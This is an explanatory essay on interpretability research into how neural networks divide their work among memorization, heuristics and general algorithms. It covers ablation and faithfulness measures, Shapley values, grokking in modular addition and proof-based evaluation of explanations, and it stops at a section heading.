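# Measuring how much of a neural network's behavior comes from memorization, heuristics and general algorithms

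## Three ways to get an answer, and what a fraction of them could mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts the weights at random values and gradually changes them until the network's outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Training doesn't require any particular method of reaching those answers, so two networks with the same score can work quite differently inside, and one network can mix several methods. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, have tried to measure this mix in several cases.

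Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 can illustrate memorization, heuristics and a general algorithm. Memorization uses a table of all 10,000 (100 × 100) sums, in which 38 + 57 is listed as 95. Heuristics are partial rules. For example, a number ending in 8 plus a number ending in 7 ends in 5, a number just under 40 plus a number just under 60 lies between 90 and 100, and two even numbers have an even sum. None of these rules alone gives the answer to 38 + 57, and the even-number rule doesn't apply to it, but the first two together give 95 because it is the only number between 90 and 100 that ends in 5. The general algorithm is the column addition taught in school, where 8 + 7 is 15, which gives a final digit of 5 and a carried 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 gives a first digit of 9.

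The table uses *memorization*, which stores the answers to particular training examples in a way that does not help with other examples. Each partial rule is a *heuristic*, a rule that is right or useful for a limited class of inputs but does not solve the task by itself. Column addition is a *general algorithm*, a single procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task, seen or unseen. A network has a *bag of heuristics* when many separate heuristics each raise the scores of certain answers, and the total scores determine the output. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this phrase for the way several language models do arithmetic.

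All three methods can score 100% on the 10,000 sums, but they differ on three-digit numbers. The table doesn't cover these, and a new one would need a million entries. The rules about last digits hold, but new rules about ranges are needed. Column addition still works, though it is harder to do in one glance because changing the last digit of one number can change every digit of the answer. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, and 445 + 555 is 1000. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) points out that this is awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because it has to produce the leading digit before it has written out any of the carrying.

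### Where the categories run together

Column addition uses a table of the 100 sums of single digits, which children learn by heart. By the definition above this is not memorization, because each entry helps with many different sums. The entry for 8 + 7 is used in the units column of 100 of the 10,000 problems, whereas an entry in the big table is used in only one. The difference between the two tables is how much their entries are reused, which is a matter of degree.

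The boundary between heuristics and algorithms is blurry in the same way. A collection of heuristics could have one last-digit rule for each of the 100 pairs of final digits, and enough range rules to narrow every sum to ten consecutive numbers. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one with the required last digit, so this collection gets all 10,000 sums right. It is as reliable as column addition on this task, and can be distinguished from it only by its large number of rules and its failure on larger numbers.

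*The generalization phase diagram* makes the point in terms of program length. A program that conjugates French verbs needs one short subroutine for each class of regular verbs and a separate one for every irregular verb. The regular subroutines cover far more cases per line of code. The essay then describes an artificial task in which a program must detect whether a ten-letter string begins with any prefix on a list. With an alphabet of 100 letters, the list has 1 prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters, 10,000 of three letters, and so on, with each group accounting for 1% of all strings. Storing a single prefix therefore raises accuracy by one percentage point, the next point requires 100 more prefixes, and the one after that requires another 10,000. Each step is somewhat more like memorizing than the one before, and there is no natural boundary where memorizing begins.

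The usual check for memorization compares scores on training examples with scores on held-out test examples, but it misses these differences. The same irregular verbs appear in both sets, so a model that has learned each one by rote does well on both.

Work on privacy uses "memorization" in a looser sense. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) defines a training text as memorized if the model gives it unusually high probability. Extraction is narrower, and means that a prompt gets the model to reproduce the text. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), a text counts as memorized if a prompt much shorter than the text can elicit it. Neither definition establishes how the model produced the output. A model can output a correct sum it has never seen, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?*, and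 that output looks the same as a recalled one.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can memorize on a large scale. They replaced the true labels in CIFAR10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with random ones. An image network of a common type still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, which is chance, while the same network trained on true labels with otherwise the same setup scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, with a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories, a larger network got 95.20% of its training labels right.

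This shows what networks can do when there is nothing else to learn, but not what they do with real labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the resulting puzzle that a learning method flexible enough to fit noise still generalizes well. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found part of the answer by training a network 100 times from different starting points, for a single pass through the data each time. With real images, the network got the same examples right in run after run, which suggests that some simple pattern covered them. With random inputs, all examples were about equally hard. Their networks learned simple patterns first and memorized later. Memorization and general rules can also coexist, and the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* argues that memorizing an exception such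 as the penguin can keep a network from distorting its general rule about birds to fit it. We therefore can't infer much from a network's capacity to memorize about how much of its behavior comes from memory. Measuring that requires looking inside the network, or at least testing it on carefully chosen inputs.

### The parts of a transformer, and how to switch them off

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another. In "38 + 57 =", for example, they bring information about both numbers to the position of the "=". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Each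 *neuron* in the MLP computes a single number, its activation, from the list at that position. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the activation and adds the result to the position's list.

Each layer adds its attention output and its MLP output to the list it receives (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into one score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as likely. Because the outputs add up, apart from a rescaling step just before the end, one can ask how much a single neuron contributed to the logit of the right answer.

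Researchers use *ablation* to learn what a component does, by switching it off and observing how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Both can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the center of the circle, a point that no input produces.

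*Activation patching* avoids some of this by using a real activation from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carried information about which city to name. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

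A *circuit* is the subset of components that carries out a given task. The usual test of a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance remains. That share is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

F = (circuit score − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds its rival's by 5 in the intact model, by 1 when every component is fixed at its average, and by 4 when only the circuit works normally. Then F = (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. Subtracting 1 avoids crediting the circuit with a difference that exists without it. Experimenters choose which score to use. Nikankin and colleagues use the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, a ratio that equals 1 whenever the model is right.

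F can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, although people read it as a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of sentence that tempt the reader into a wrong first reading. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.20 and the other 3.48, so the second circuit alone showed more than three times the effect of the whole model. Faithfulness can also be negative, when the circuit alone prefers the wrong answer, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the value for the same circuit changes with the ablation method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, keeps two summary scores for this reason. One rewards circuits that perform well on the task, and the other rewards circuits that match the full model and penalizes those that overshoot it.

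High faithfulness shows which part of the network can produce a behavior, but not how that part produces it. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, come close to perfect faithfulness on making verbs agree with their subjects. Those neurons might hold a rule about singular and plural, or a long list of noun and verb pairs, and F would be the same. To sort them into memorization, heuristics and algorithm, someone must also work out what the circuit computes.

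### Four denominators

Once someone has done that sorting, we could measure each mechanism's share of at least four quantities. Suppose a network contains a column addition algorithm that handles all 10,000 sums, and a lookup table with the answers to 2,000 sums from its training set. Column addition adds 4 to the logit of the correct answer for every sum, and the table adds 6 for each sum it contains. The table takes 16,000 bits to write down, at 8 bits per answer, and column addition takes 1,000.

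| Percentage of what | Table | Column addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs the mechanism can supply | 20% | 100% | 120% |
| Accuracy lost when it is gone | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Contribution to the correct logit, over all sums | 23% | 77% | 100% |
| Description length | 94% | 6% | 100% |

The question "How much of this network's addition is memorized?" therefore has four correct answers: 20%, 0%, 23% and 94%. Restricting the logit count to the 2,000 sums in the table gives a fifth answer, 60%.

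Counting outputs requires no access to the network's internals. The experimenter works out what answer each mechanism would give to each input and counts how often the network's answer matches. As the top row shows, this method cannot distinguish between mechanisms that give the same answer, so only inputs on which they disagree are informative.

Accuracy lost under ablation instead measures how much the answers depend on a component. An answer stays right until a rival overtakes it, so this measure can differ sharply from the component's share of the logit. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. They then replaced the activations of one neuron in one model, and two neurons in each of the others, with activations from the opposite kind of statement. This removed between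 52.7% and 56.6% of the right verdict's logit lead over the wrong one. In all four models the right verdict still led on average, so the neurons account for over half of the margin without half of the verdicts depending on them.

The percentage also depends on how strongly the experimenter changes the activation. Ahmad and colleagues place all such interventions on one scale, with the normal activation at +1, the halfway point between the two kinds of statement at 0, and the full swap at −1. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average also corresponds to a point on this scale, but that point depends on the data and experimenters seldom check it. Two teams that ablate the same neuron in different ways can therefore report different percentages even if neither made a mistake.

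Description length measures how much of what the network stores belongs to each mechanism. Morris and colleagues count the bits needed to encode a training text with the help of a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the data, then subtract the bits needed when the trained model is also available. The difference is the information the trained model stores about that particular text. To find the upper limit, they trained transformers on random strings, which have no general patterns to learn, so every stored bit is memorization. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter; one with 6.86 million parameters stored roughly 25 million bits. On ordinary text, models memorized until they reached this capacity, then memorized less of particular texts as they learned general patterns instead.

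For ordinary text, the reference is a larger model of the same family, trained on much more data. Predictions that the larger model also makes count as generalization. This separates memorization from everything else, but it cannot distinguish many heuristics from one general algorithm, because the reference model may itself be using heuristics.

### Why the shares need not add to 100%

The invented network can answer the 2,000 sums in its table using either the table or column addition. Removing just one of these mechanisms doesn't change its accuracy on those sums, but removing both reduces it to zero. An experimenter who tests one mechanism at a time would therefore conclude that neither contributes to the answers.

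Philosophers of causation illustrate the problem with a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller uses the story to argue that experiments on single components systematically miss redundant causes. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's matters only if she misses. Researchers have found something like this in real models. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete "After Ann and Ben left the shop, Ben gave the bag to" with "Ann". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end, and a group of backup heads takes over when these fail. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) scored each group by the effect of patching it alone. The backups got 0.74 and the primary heads 0.14, the reverse of their roles in the intact model. When the researchers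 held other components downstream at their normal values, so that nothing could compensate, the primary heads scored higher, at 1.16 against 0.60.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation when ablating one attention layer made another increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in many later layers of several models, though it was noisy and incomplete. Researchers disagree about how much of this is true redundancy. Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of it to components that always push against the model's answer, and push less when the signal they oppose weakens. On that account, ablation reduces this opposition and does not activate a backup component. Mueller himself cautions that the effects of similar components usually add together, so each still makes a measurable difference. Either way, the drop after a single ablation can understate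 the component's contribution.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose a network has only the last-digit rule and the range rule. Removing the range rule leaves about twenty candidates, all ending in 5, and removing the last-digit rule instead leaves ten. Apart from lucky guesses, removing either rule eliminates all of the accuracy, so each rule's share is 100% and the two shares add up to 200%.

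The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of how to divide a team's winnings, is a standard way to make the shares add up. The mechanisms are added back to an empty network one at a time, and each mechanism's Shapley value is how much the score rises when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. If two mechanisms each suffice alone, the first one added raises the score from 0 to 100% and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 50%. In the invented network, the 2,000 shared sums are split evenly and the other 8,000 go to column addition, so the table gets 10% and column addition gets 90%.

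Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the method to image networks. They show that it is the only division that adds up to the full score, gives nothing to parts that have no effect, gives interchangeable parts equal shares, and gives each part the sum of its separate shares when several scores are added together. Because the number of subsets to test doubles with every added part, they worked from random samples. In a network with 17,216 filters, the image-network counterpart of neurons, removing the ten with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty at random did not change accuracy. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reduces the computation by applying the formula only to the three kinds of input that an attention head receives.

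A Shapley value is still a convention for sharing credit, and unlike an ablation, it doesn't show whether the network would work without a given mechanism. In the network with only a last-digit rule and a range rule, whichever rule is added first contributes nothing and the second brings the score to 100%, so the average is again 50% each. A network that would work with either mechanism alone gets the same even split.

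## Modular addition: a small network whose algorithm is known

Modular addition wraps around to 0 at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 5 is 3 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems and kept the rest for testing. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and it output a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

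Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or full passes through the training problems. The network soon got every training problem right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen problems climbed to almost 100% only after about 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late and sudden rise *grokking*. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small mathematical tasks.

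The network appears to have memorized the training problems and later switched to a general algorithm. To check this, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network computes, then went back through training to see when the parts of that computation appeared.

### Adding on a circle

The algorithm is easier to follow modulo 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart. Adding 5 and 4 means starting at 0, turning five steps, and then turning four more. The nine steps go once around the circle and end at 2, which is 9 modulo 7.

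A network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined turn:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The number 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first formula gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2.

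The network still has to turn this position into a score for each candidate answer c. Writing C for the angle of c, it computes

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

which equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. On a single circle, the neighbors of the right answer score almost as well. A second circle, on which the numbers 0 to 6 go around twice, helps to separate them:

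| Candidate for 5 + 4 modulo 7 | Once around | Twice around | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score grows from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two circles give high scores to different wrong answers and only the right answer scores high on both.

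Modulo 113, a single circle gives the runner-up a score of 0.998, so several circles are essential. The number of times that the numbers go around a circle is its frequency, k. The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6. The full formula is

logit of c ≈ sum over the five k of α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

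where α_k is the weight of each frequency.

This formula, with only five adjustable weights, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, the scores it gives each candidate answer, over all pairs of inputs. The 95% is not the share of problems solved. To test the effect of the other 5%, Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values and measured the *loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A loss of 0 means complete confidence in the right answer, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.7. On unseen problems the loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the unexplained 5% had made the network's predictions slightly worse.

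The neurons affect the logits mainly through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. In the reverse test, removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. By the ablation measure, the circular algorithm accounts for all of the finished network's accuracy.

### Following the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues turned these two tests into measures they could apply at any point in training. Both rely on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of regular waves. Applying it to the logits separates the waves at the key frequencies from the rest.

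*Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the algorithm's waves and a constant remain. It measures how well the circular algorithm would do without interference. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training problems after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread thinly over all the waves, and removing a few should have little effect on them. Excluded loss should therefore stay low if the network gets its training answers from memory, and be high if it gets them from the circular algorithm.

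The two measures divide training into three phases:

| | Memorization (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to 9,400) | Cleanup (to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on training problems | Falls | Low | Low |
| Loss on unseen problems | High | High | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, an ordinary test would show no change, even though the network is gradually switching from memorized answers to the circular algorithm on the training problems. Accuracy jumps only in the last phase, when the algorithm is already in place and the memorized answers are disappearing.

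Accuracy jumps because it depends only on which logit is highest. On an unseen problem, the circular algorithm raises the right answer's logit, while the memorizing weights add irregular amounts to every answer's logit. If the algorithm puts the right answer 2 ahead of the others but the memorizing weights add 3 more to a wrong answer than to the right one, the network is wrong. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) gives this explanation and places the jump at the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorized one. Every unseen problem depends on the same few circles, so most of them reach that point at about the same time.

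Neither loss is a percentage, and the two don't add up to a fixed total. A low excluded loss shows that memorization is enough to solve the training problems, but the circular algorithm may still contribute to solving them. Both measures can be calculated only after training, because they depend on the five frequencies that the experimenters found in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

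*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that memorization and the general algorithm are less separate than excluded loss assumes. It studies a simpler network, without attention, that adds modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete as they grow. The frequency with the best combination of initial strength and alignment between the neuron's input and output weights comes to dominate. When the network is trained on only part of the addition table, it first memorizes using a distorted version of the circular solution, in which the other frequencies are still present. It later improves partly by removing them. If some of the memorization uses frequencies that later dominate, excluded loss will attribute that part to the algorithm.

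He and colleagues also found that the only problems the memorizing network solved outside its training set were training problems with the inputs swapped, such as 8 + 3 when it had trained on 3 + 8. Their network adds the representations of its two inputs before doing anything else, so it processes both orders identically, and those test problems weren't really new.

Both accounts leave open why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent the circular solution does not explain why training reaches it, and derives the waves from statistics of the training data.

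### Why the general circuit wins

By epoch 1,400, the network had almost no loss on its training problems, but it kept changing, probably because of *weight decay*, which continually shrinks all the weights during training. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell sharply during cleanup. These networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, developed this into a theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Training with weight decay minimizes

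total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits reduce the prediction loss by making the network more confident, but they require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from small weights. Suppose that a memorizing circuit and a general one both answer the training problems correctly. Shrinking the less efficient circuit and enlarging the other can then give the same logits for less weight, so training keeps moving in that direction.

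Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. In the invented network of the previous section, the lookup table took 8 bits per sum and column addition took 1,000 bits in all, so the table took fewer bits for fewer than 125 sums. Varma and colleagues make the same argument about weights. A memorizing circuit has to grow with almost every new example, while a general circuit can stay the same because it already handles the example. So there should be a *critical dataset size* at which the two are equally efficient, and below which weight decay favors memorization.

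They checked how large the weights had to be for each kind of circuit by training networks that contained only that kind. For pure memorization they trained on random answers. For the general algorithm they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the circular solution supplied more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce logits of a given size, while the general ones did not, although the size they needed varied a good deal from run to run.

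The theory also led to then untested predictions. One was that if a grokked network continues training on a part of the data smaller than the critical size, the general circuit should lose its advantage. Varma and colleagues found this reversal, which they call *ungrokking*. Networks that had solved every problem fell to near-zero accuracy on the problems left out of the smaller set. Accuracy dropped abruptly once the set shrank below a certain size, which was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as predicted. The smaller set contained only correct examples from the original data, so the network lost a correct general algorithm without training on any example that contradicted it.

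When the training set is near the critical size, the two circuits might both contribute to the network's output. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training problems, at least six settled at a middling accuracy on unseen problems, in one case 83%. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking*. It is the closest example in this literature of a stable mixture of memorization and a general algorithm, and it was hard to produce. The final accuracy is a poor measure of the mixture, because a small change in the ratio of the two circuits changes the accuracy sharply.

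Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain grokking without weight decay. Other researchers have observed this, though it is slower and harder to obtain. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker. Their explanation also assumes that the task has no circuits of intermediate efficiency between the memorizing and the general ones, which they don't expect to be true of realistic tasks.

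### Speed and size

Efficiency determines which circuit should win in the end, but a network groks only if it memorizes first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long each process takes in two-layer transformers of many sizes. Most of their experiments used modular division, with half of all problems for training. They timed memorization on random answers containing the same amount of information as the real ones, and timed generalization as the number of epochs needed to reach 99% on unseen problems. Two formulas fit the results fairly well:

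memorization time ≈ B × e^(γf)

generalization time ≈ A × p^a × P^(−b)

Here p is the modulus, P is the number of parameters, and f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the training answers would fill. The fitted values of γ and b are 15.5 and 1.11. If a model's size doubles, so that f falls from 40% to 20%, the first formula predicts that memorization will become about 22 times faster, and the second that generalization will become only about twice as fast.

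Small models therefore generalize before they memorize, even when they have room for the whole training set. Storing the answers to half of the problems modulo 113 takes about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their models, so memorizing these answers needs about 55,000 parameters, but models somewhat larger than this generalized without delay. Grokking began near the size at which memorizing and generalizing took the same time. Across ten moduli, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

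In very large models, memorization time levels off at a few epochs while generalization time keeps falling, so the formulas predict that the two will cross a second time, beyond which grokking stops again. They also predict that the range of model sizes between the crossings narrows as the modulus grows and vanishes at a modulus of about 168. The range did narrow, but the cutoff was not sharp. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking above it, at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. How much a network relies on memorization therefore depends on its size and on when in training it is measured, as well as on the data.

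### A second way around the circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the algorithm described so far the *Clock* and compare it with another, the *Pizza*. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. Zhong and colleagues trained one network on addition modulo 59 with ordinary attention, and another in which attention only passed on a fixed average of the two inputs. The second network also placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy, but it used the Pizza, which works from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions.

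All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. To add two numbers, the Pizza finds their midpoint and identifies the line, as one might find which slice of a pizza an olive is on. Its logits are

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the same as in the Clock algorithm. The first is the distance from the center to the midpoint between the two numbers, which is zero when the numbers lie opposite each other. The midpoint then carries no information about their sum. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

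This weakness lets us tell the two algorithms apart. The logit of the right answer depends strongly on the difference between the inputs in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues score this dependence from 0 to 1, with lower values meaning stronger dependence. The network without real attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one scored 0.85. As they gradually mixed real attention into the network, it switched from the Pizza to the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp and came later in wider networks.

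A single Pizza circle is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it fails when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the Pizza network, it solved 32.8% of the problems. With three circles it solved 91.4%, and with all six it solved 100%. Three of the six have twice the frequency of the others, so inputs that are opposite on one circle are close together on another. Together, these heuristics amount to a general algorithm because they fail on different inputs, just as enough rules about last digits and ranges solved every sum below 100.

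The Clock and the Pizza can be seen as two algorithms or one, depending on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. Each group of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the correct answer is the one that all the sets share.

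### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

All the measures so far test an explanation by switching off parts of the network. Another approach is to measure how much the explanation shortens a proof that the network is accurate. The crudest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers. This is exact, but it is long and requires no understanding of how the network works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof.

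Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on an even simpler task than modular addition. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. The head gives each number roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

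| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of the attention head as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof works because, in this kind of network, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee correct answers on all their mixtures. The third uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends on its size and hardly at all on the number in the last position, so one check can cover many combinations of numbers. Structure shortens a proof because one argument applies to all the inputs that the network processes in the same way. A lookup table has no such pattern, so we can't infer anything about the next entry from 999 correct ones, and a proof has to examine them all.

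The third proof loses 30 percentage points of accuracy because the explanation leaves out small irregularities, not because the network memorized 30% of its answers. Suppose that 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If the directions are unrelated, the total will usually be around 1, and a right answer with a lead of 5 is safe. A proof that doesn't establish the directions has to allow for all the errors pointing the wrong way, which gives a total of 10. Doing better requires calculating the errors case by case, which makes the proof long again. Gross and colleagues found that this compounding of unstructured noise made some of their shortest proofs useless, although the actual errors were small. A long proof can therefore be a sign of memorization, of harmless noise, or of a pattern that nobody has noticed yet.

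Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, brought the method to the Pizza network. Earlier work had described what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but had confirmed the step between them only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle, φ, and that these angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The neuron's effect on the logits has an angle of 2φ. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one per neuron. With infinitely many neurons the area would be exactly

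∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and k now includes the factor 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs.

Across the network's four frequencies, the actual error of this approximation was between 3% and 5%. The upper bound that Yip and colleagues could guarantee without trying all the inputs was between 48% and 70%. A bound under 100% shows that the explanation has some content, but this one is more than ten times the actual error, so much about the placement of the rectangles remains unexplained. They also explained why the network's logits fit the Clock's formula better than the Pizza's, with 98% of the variance against 86%. Each neuron carries a weaker wave at double its main frequency, and this wave supports the right answer in exactly the cases where the Pizza fails.

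Researchers can also use proofs to settle disputes about how a network works. Two teams had given different explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations, a task in the same mathematical family as modular addition. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not derive a useful guarantee of accuracy from either explanation. Using a new explanation that draws on both, they proved that 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects were at least 95% accurate, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. Both earlier teams had found real patterns in the weights, but neither explanation covered enough of the computation to predict the networks' answers.

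### An algorithm that could be named in advance

These measurements all depend on knowing what to look for. Mathematicians have long used waves to analyze addition on a cycle, so once Nanda and colleagues saw regular waves in the network, they could write down a complete algorithm and separate exactly the part of the logits that belonged to it from the rest. They could also test all 12,769 possible inputs. Researchers can't do either for most of what a language model does.

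Even a small change to the task can make restricted loss unreliable. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied it to modular subtraction and found that keeping only the key frequencies gave a much higher loss than the full network's. Some frequencies that did not qualify as key mattered in combination with the others. A researcher who relied on restricted loss alone here would conclude that the network had only partly learned a general algorithm.

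Not all networks that add perfectly use circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to 100% accuracy met their strict test for a circular arrangement of the numbers. With two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms those networks use for later study.

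## Modular addition with wrong labels: separating memorized noise from the rule

Excluded loss measures memorization indirectly, by removing a known algorithm and checking how well the rest of the network does on its training problems. Training on deliberately wrong labels lets experimenters measure it more directly, because memorization and the rule then give different answers. If 38 + 57 modulo 97 is labeled with a random number such as 12, the rule still gives 95, so a network that reliably outputs 12 must have memorized the label.

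*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) describes the outcome with two fractions. The memorized fraction is the share of mislabeled training examples for which the network outputs the wrong label, and the retained fraction is the share for which it outputs the true one. The two can add up to less than 100% because the network can also give another answer. With ten possible answers and every label wrong, a network that had stored nothing would still match about 11% of the wrong labels by chance. With 97 or 113 possible answers, this falls to about 1%, which makes modular addition a good task for the method.

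The method shows that a network has stored something, but not how. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained image networks on random labels. With more examples, a network needed to see each one fewer times to learn them all, even when the images were random pixels. A lookup table with a separate entry for each example would not behave this way.

### Periodic and non-periodic neurons

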